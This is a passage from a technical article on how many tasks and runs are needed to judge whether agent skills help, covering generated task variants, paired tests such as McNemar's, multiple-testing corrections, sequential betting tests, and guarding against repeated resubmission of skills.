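The best presentation skill raised the average grade from 4.04 to 4.27, while another lowered it to 3.96. Of the 18 skills for presentations, posters and websites, seven raised grades compared with using no skill, one left them unchanged and ten lowered them, mostly by small amounts. For reports and data visualisations, the average gain was less than 0.04. Four researchers who checked a sample of the work judged about 6% of the automatic grades unreasonable, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

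These tasks have no fixed answers to store, and the researchers can keep generating new ones from recent material. But they did not record the skills' hashes before creating the tasks, as a commit-and-reveal exam requires. The results are therefore better evidence about whether popular skills help with new work than about whether any of them contains memorised details.

A new task may also depend on the skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) generated about 1,000 tasks from the text of 500 public skills. The researchers all work at Tessl, which runs a skill registry. A language model graded each result twice, once for completing the task and once for following the skill's preferences, such as its choice of library. An agent without the skill can therefore lose points for choosing a different library that works equally well.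 According to Chettupalli and Dingari, the study reports that skills raised scores by 5.5 to 22 points across 19 combinations of model and harness.

Having a model write new tasks from a skill is useful for checking whether agents follow the skill, but it could easily miss a rule that only works for the original tasks. If an invoice skill says to always compare column F with column J, the model may well produce workbooks with exactly that layout.

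### What new variants cannot test

Producing a correct answer for every new task is a bigger obstacle to generating tasks than cost. Each of the live studies on generated tasks cost less than $10 in model fees. In *SkillBuffBench*, by Dong and colleagues, each scientific task needs a request written by a person, a reference solution and a verifier. Some verifiers check that the agent draws no conclusion in its report when the evidence is too weak. To generate hundreds of such tasks, a program would have to determine what the evidence in each new dataset supports, which may be as hard as the task itself.

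Automatic generation also favours work that is easy to set up. Shaposhnikov and colleagues excluded skills that need an existing code repository, a database, a running service or a conversation with the user. Of the skills they had collected, 19% needed a repository, and agents at work often need several of these at once.

Even with a reliable verifier, the new tasks may differ only superficially from the old ones. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, follows the rule that changing a name or a constant "creates a variation, not a new family". Its test tasks differ from its development tasks in content and solution structure.

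The smallest change to a task is to reword the request. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) gave the system that wrote and repaired skills one wording of each request and withheld three paraphrases. Skills produced with the paper's method passed on 90.3% of the withheld paraphrases, compared with 71.0% for the comparison method. A high score shows that a skill doesn't depend on the exact wording of a request, but not that it works on a different task.

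Changing the numbers exposes more task-bound rules, but not all of them. If the invoice generator always puts the two amounts in columns F and J, the column rule will work on every task it generates, no matter how many the examiner draws or how well they are hidden. A generator that also varied the layout would expose the rule, but whoever writes it would have to realise that layouts differ between companies.

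## How many tasks and runs does a sound verdict need?

An evaluator probably needs between 55 and 135 tasks, each attempted three times with the skill and three times without, to confirm that a skill helps as much as a typical good one in *SkillsBench*. With one attempt per condition, confirming an improvement of 5 percentage points takes several hundred tasks. Many of the transfer experiments run a few dozen held-out tasks once each, which is enough to detect a very large effect but not a moderate one.

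### What a few dozen tasks can show

Zhong and colleagues tested their brain-scan skills on 28 held-out tasks, with one run for each combination of model and library. The largest gain from swapping libraries was 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, when GLM-4.7-flash used another model's library instead of its own. That gain is equivalent to about 2.5 of the 28 tasks, since the benchmark gives partial credit. Piao and colleagues had between 17 and 40 test tasks per benchmark, so one task changes a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points.

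Differences of this size can appear even when the skill hasn't changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

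Chance affects scores more on a smaller set of tasks. If it affects each task independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes 1.5 × √(500/28), or about 6 points, on 28 tasks. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is as large as the best gain from swapping brain-scan libraries. This is a rough estimate, because agents' results may vary more or less between runs on brain scans than on software bugs.

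### Comparing results task by task

An evaluator can learn more from a small set of tasks by comparing the results with and without the skill on each task, instead of comparing the two averages. Some tasks are hard with or without the skill, and pairing removes much of this variation in difficulty. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired method typically needed less than half as many questions as a method that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated.

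The standard paired method for pass/fail results is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result differs with and without the skill. If the skill makes no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been fixed or broken.

Suppose a skill fixes five of 28 tasks and breaks one, raising the pass rate by 14.3 percentage points. If the skill made no difference, each of the six changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a fair coin toss. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, of which seven have at least five heads and another seven have at least five tails. The probability of a result at least this uneven would therefore be 14/64, or 0.22. This is the p-value, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

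| Fixed | Broken | Lift on 28 tasks (pp) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +14.3 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 8 | +14.3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | +17.9 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | +21.4 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1 | +25.0 | 0.04 |

The first two rows have the same lift, but the second is weaker evidence because many tasks changed in both directions. Readers can't see this difference in a paper that reports only the lift.

A p-value of 0.22 doesn't mean that the skill is useless. Let F be the share of tasks that a skill fixes and B the share that it breaks. Kotawala's formula for the number of tasks that give an 80% chance of detecting the effect then becomes:

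tasks needed = 7.85 × (F + B − (F − B)²) / (F − B)²

With F = 5/28 and B = 1/28, a test needs about 75 tasks. If the skill really fixes and breaks tasks at those rates, a test with 28 tasks will usually fail to detect the improvement.

The coin-toss calculation is exact, but many programs use a bell-curve approximation, which would give 0.10 here instead of 0.22. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such approximations usually make error bars far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. McNemar's test can't handle partial credit, but the random-sign test that Han and colleagues used for their software skills can.

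### Why repeated runs are not extra tasks

Suppose the evaluator now runs the same 28 tasks three times and gets the same results each time. If the runs are counted as 84 separate tasks, the skill has fixed 15 and broken three, and the p-value falls from 0.22 to 0.008. But the evaluator has learned nothing about how the skill does on other tasks. If the skill fixed one of the five tasks because it happens to name the right file format, three successful runs confirm only that it helps with that task.

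The remedy is to average the runs for each task before comparing configurations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 across five tasks in a single run. One task favoured it by 0.300, which added 0.060 to the average, so the other four together slightly favoured its rival. The author ran everything three times and averaged the results into one score per configuration for each task, which left five paired observations rather than fifteen. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also corrects for the mistake of treating repeated runs as independent, which makes a result look more precise than it is.

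Repeating runs is still useful because it reduces the variation due to luck within a task. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, detecting a lift of 10 points with 80% probability took 137 tasks with one attempt per task in each condition, or 50 tasks with three. The second plan needs 150 attempts per condition, slightly more than the first. Repeating runs therefore makes sense when suitable tasks are scarce, but if a task generator is available, using new tasks takes slightly fewer attempts.

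Different tasks can also overlap in what they reveal. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with school mathematics problems made from templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from its own template, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. A standard formula gives the number of independent problems that such a set is worth:

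equivalent number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of problems, m is the number from each source, and ρ measures how similar results are within a source, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so the 100 problems gave only as much information as about 13 independent ones. Results for software bugs from the same code repository were much less similar, so 40 bugs from two repositories gave as much information as about 26 chosen at random.

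These figures describe a model's score. Lift may vary less between sources, because pairing removes some of the shared difficulty. But tasks from one generator also share a source, so drawing more of them adds little evidence about work from other sources.

### Testing many skills at once

When an evaluator tests many skills, some useless ones will pass by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of such false passes among all passes. It sorts the p-values from m tests, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the k results with the smallest p-values.

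Chettupalli and Dingari applied this correction to the published results of two benchmarks. *SWE-Skills-Bench* has 392 results, one for each of 98 skills under four combinations of model and harness. Five of them count as helpful without the correction, and none do with it.

With such a small benchmark, any other outcome was unlikely. Each result comes from ten pairs of attempts, and even ten wins out of ten give a one-sided p-value of only 1/1024, or about 0.001. A single result would need a p-value below 0.05/392, or about 0.0001, to pass by itself, so at least eight results would have needed perfect records for any to pass. Still, the five results are probably not all luck, because the same skills gave an average lift of 7.9 points on the other three combinations.

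Pooling the four combinations gives each skill 40 pairs, and one skill then survives the correction. But those pairs come from four attempts at the same ten requirements, so treating them as independent may overstate the evidence.

The results on *SkillsBench* are more favourable. Each of its 87 tasks has 18 pairs, one for each combination of model and harness, and the skills for 21 tasks pass after correction. To check these passes, Chettupalli and Dingari repeatedly split the 18 combinations into random halves. Skills that passed on one half had an average lift of 57 points on the other, and the lift was positive 99% of the time.

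However, all 18 pairs for a skill come from the same task. The 21 passes are strong evidence that those skills help many different agents with the task each was tested on, but an answer key would also pass.

### Judging skills as the results arrive

The corrected analysis works only when it is run once, after all the results are in. But a registry has to judge skills as people submit them, and ideally it would stop a test early when the answer seems clear. If an evaluator recalculates the p-value of a standard test after every task and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, each check gives a useless skill another chance to pass by luck. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, a standard test used this way passed 20% to 34.5% of useless skills instead of 5%.

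They use a betting test instead. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the skill before each task. After the task, the wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × D/2)

D is 1 if only the attempt with the skill passed (a win), −1 if only the attempt without it passed (a loss), and 0 if both had the same result (a tie). With a fixed bet of one half, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.25, a loss multiplies it by 0.75, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The skill passes when the wealth reaches 20. Fourteen straight wins are enough, because they bring the wealth to 22.7 (1.25¹⁴), while thirteen bring it to 18.2. The skill that fixed five tasks and broke one would have a wealth of only 2.3.

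The threshold is 20 because that limits the chance of approving a useless skill to 5%. For a useless skill, wins and losses are equally likely, so the wealth stays the same on average. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every task and stop at any time.

Fixed bets of one half are cautious. The researchers recommend spreading the starting wealth over many bet sizes instead, which allows a verdict after seven straight wins. When a skill adds 10 points, this version of the test needs 148 tasks on average. An ordinary fixed-size test, which cannot stop early, needs 137 for the same 80% chance of detecting the gain. When the skill is useless, the recommended version runs for 227 tasks on average before rejecting it.

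With 18 pairs per skill, 17 of the 87 *SkillsBench* skills pass this test when each has its own 5% threshold. A growing registry also has to limit false passes across all its tests, including future ones, so the researchers give each new test only part of the error allowance. The first test gets 2.2%, which raises the required wealth from 20 to about 46. If the first skill fails, the second test gets 0.7% and requires wealth of about 140. Each pass loosens the later thresholds. Under this rule, only 2.4 skills pass on average when the 87 arrive in random order, compared with 21 in the one-off analysis.

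### How many tasks would be enough?

To estimate how many tasks a registry would need, Chettupalli and Dingari took the 60 *SkillsBench* skills with a positive lift and drew repeatedly from each skill's 18 results, treating each draw as a new hidden task. The median skill needed 56 tasks (95% interval 31 to 75) to pass the betting test at the 5% threshold, and 135 (62 to 178) to pass when limiting errors across a library of 87 skills. Each result compares three attempts with the skill and three without, so 135 tasks would take 810 runs.

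The estimate assumes that a skill's lift varies between hidden tasks the same way it varies between agents on one task. The researchers can't test this with the published data. A skill that helps almost every agent with its own task may help with few others, and a sound verdict on it would then need far more tasks.

The figures are also optimistic because some of the 60 skills were selected on lucky results. When the researchers selected skills using half of the agents and drew results from the same half, the library-wide estimate was 75 tasks. It rose to 109 when they drew results from the other half.

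Smaller lifts take many more tasks to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the lift. If detecting a lift of 10 points takes 137 tasks in an ordinary test with one attempt per condition, detecting 5 points takes about four times as many, or roughly 550. Exchanging skills between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced an average lift of 4.2 points, so confirming a lift of that size on a single benchmark would probably take more than 550 tasks.

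### Resubmitting until a skill passes

A valid test can still fail to keep out useless skills if authors can resubmit them. In the simulations, the betting test passed a useless skill in about 2.7% of exams. If an author submits the skill 20 times, perhaps changing a few words each time, the probability that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.973²⁰, or about 42%. The simulated figure was 42.4%. It rose to 98.1% when the evaluator instead used a 95% confidence interval and rechecked it during each exam.

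The fix is to give all versions of a skill one shared error allowance. If the total is 5%, the first attempt might get 2.2%, the second 0.7% and the third 0.4%, with later shares shrinking fast enough that the sum never exceeds 5%. This schedule cut the useless skill's chance of passing within 20 attempts to 2.4%.

Honest authors have to test their skills on moderately more tasks. For the median *SkillsBench* skill, the stricter first threshold adds about 14 tasks, and succeeding on the second attempt instead of the first adds another 18. The scheme also depends on the registry recognising resubmissions, because an author who returns under a new name with a rewritten file gets a fresh allowance.

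### Choosing the best of many transfers

Testing many pairs of author and recipient and reporting the best one raises the chance of a false pass, as resubmission does. A useless skill tested independently on four recipients, with a 5% threshold for each test, has a 19% chance of passing at least once. With six tests, the chance is 26%.

The gain of 0.089 was the largest of six pairings. If all the libraries were equally good and scores varied between runs by the 6 points estimated earlier, the largest of six gains would average about 8 to 11 points by chance alone, depending on how many pairings share a comparison run. Two of the pairings share GLM-4.7-flash's run with its own library, so if that run scored low by chance, both gains are too large. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of repeated runs limits what they can conclude from small differences.

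*evalci* corrects for every comparison an evaluator has made, not only the ones they report. Holm's method, one of those it offers, compares the smallest of six p-values with 0.05/6, or about 0.008. To pass on 28 pass/fail tasks, the best pairing would have to fix eight and break none. Alternatively, the evaluator can use these results only to choose one of the six pairings, then test it on new tasks at the usual 5% threshold.
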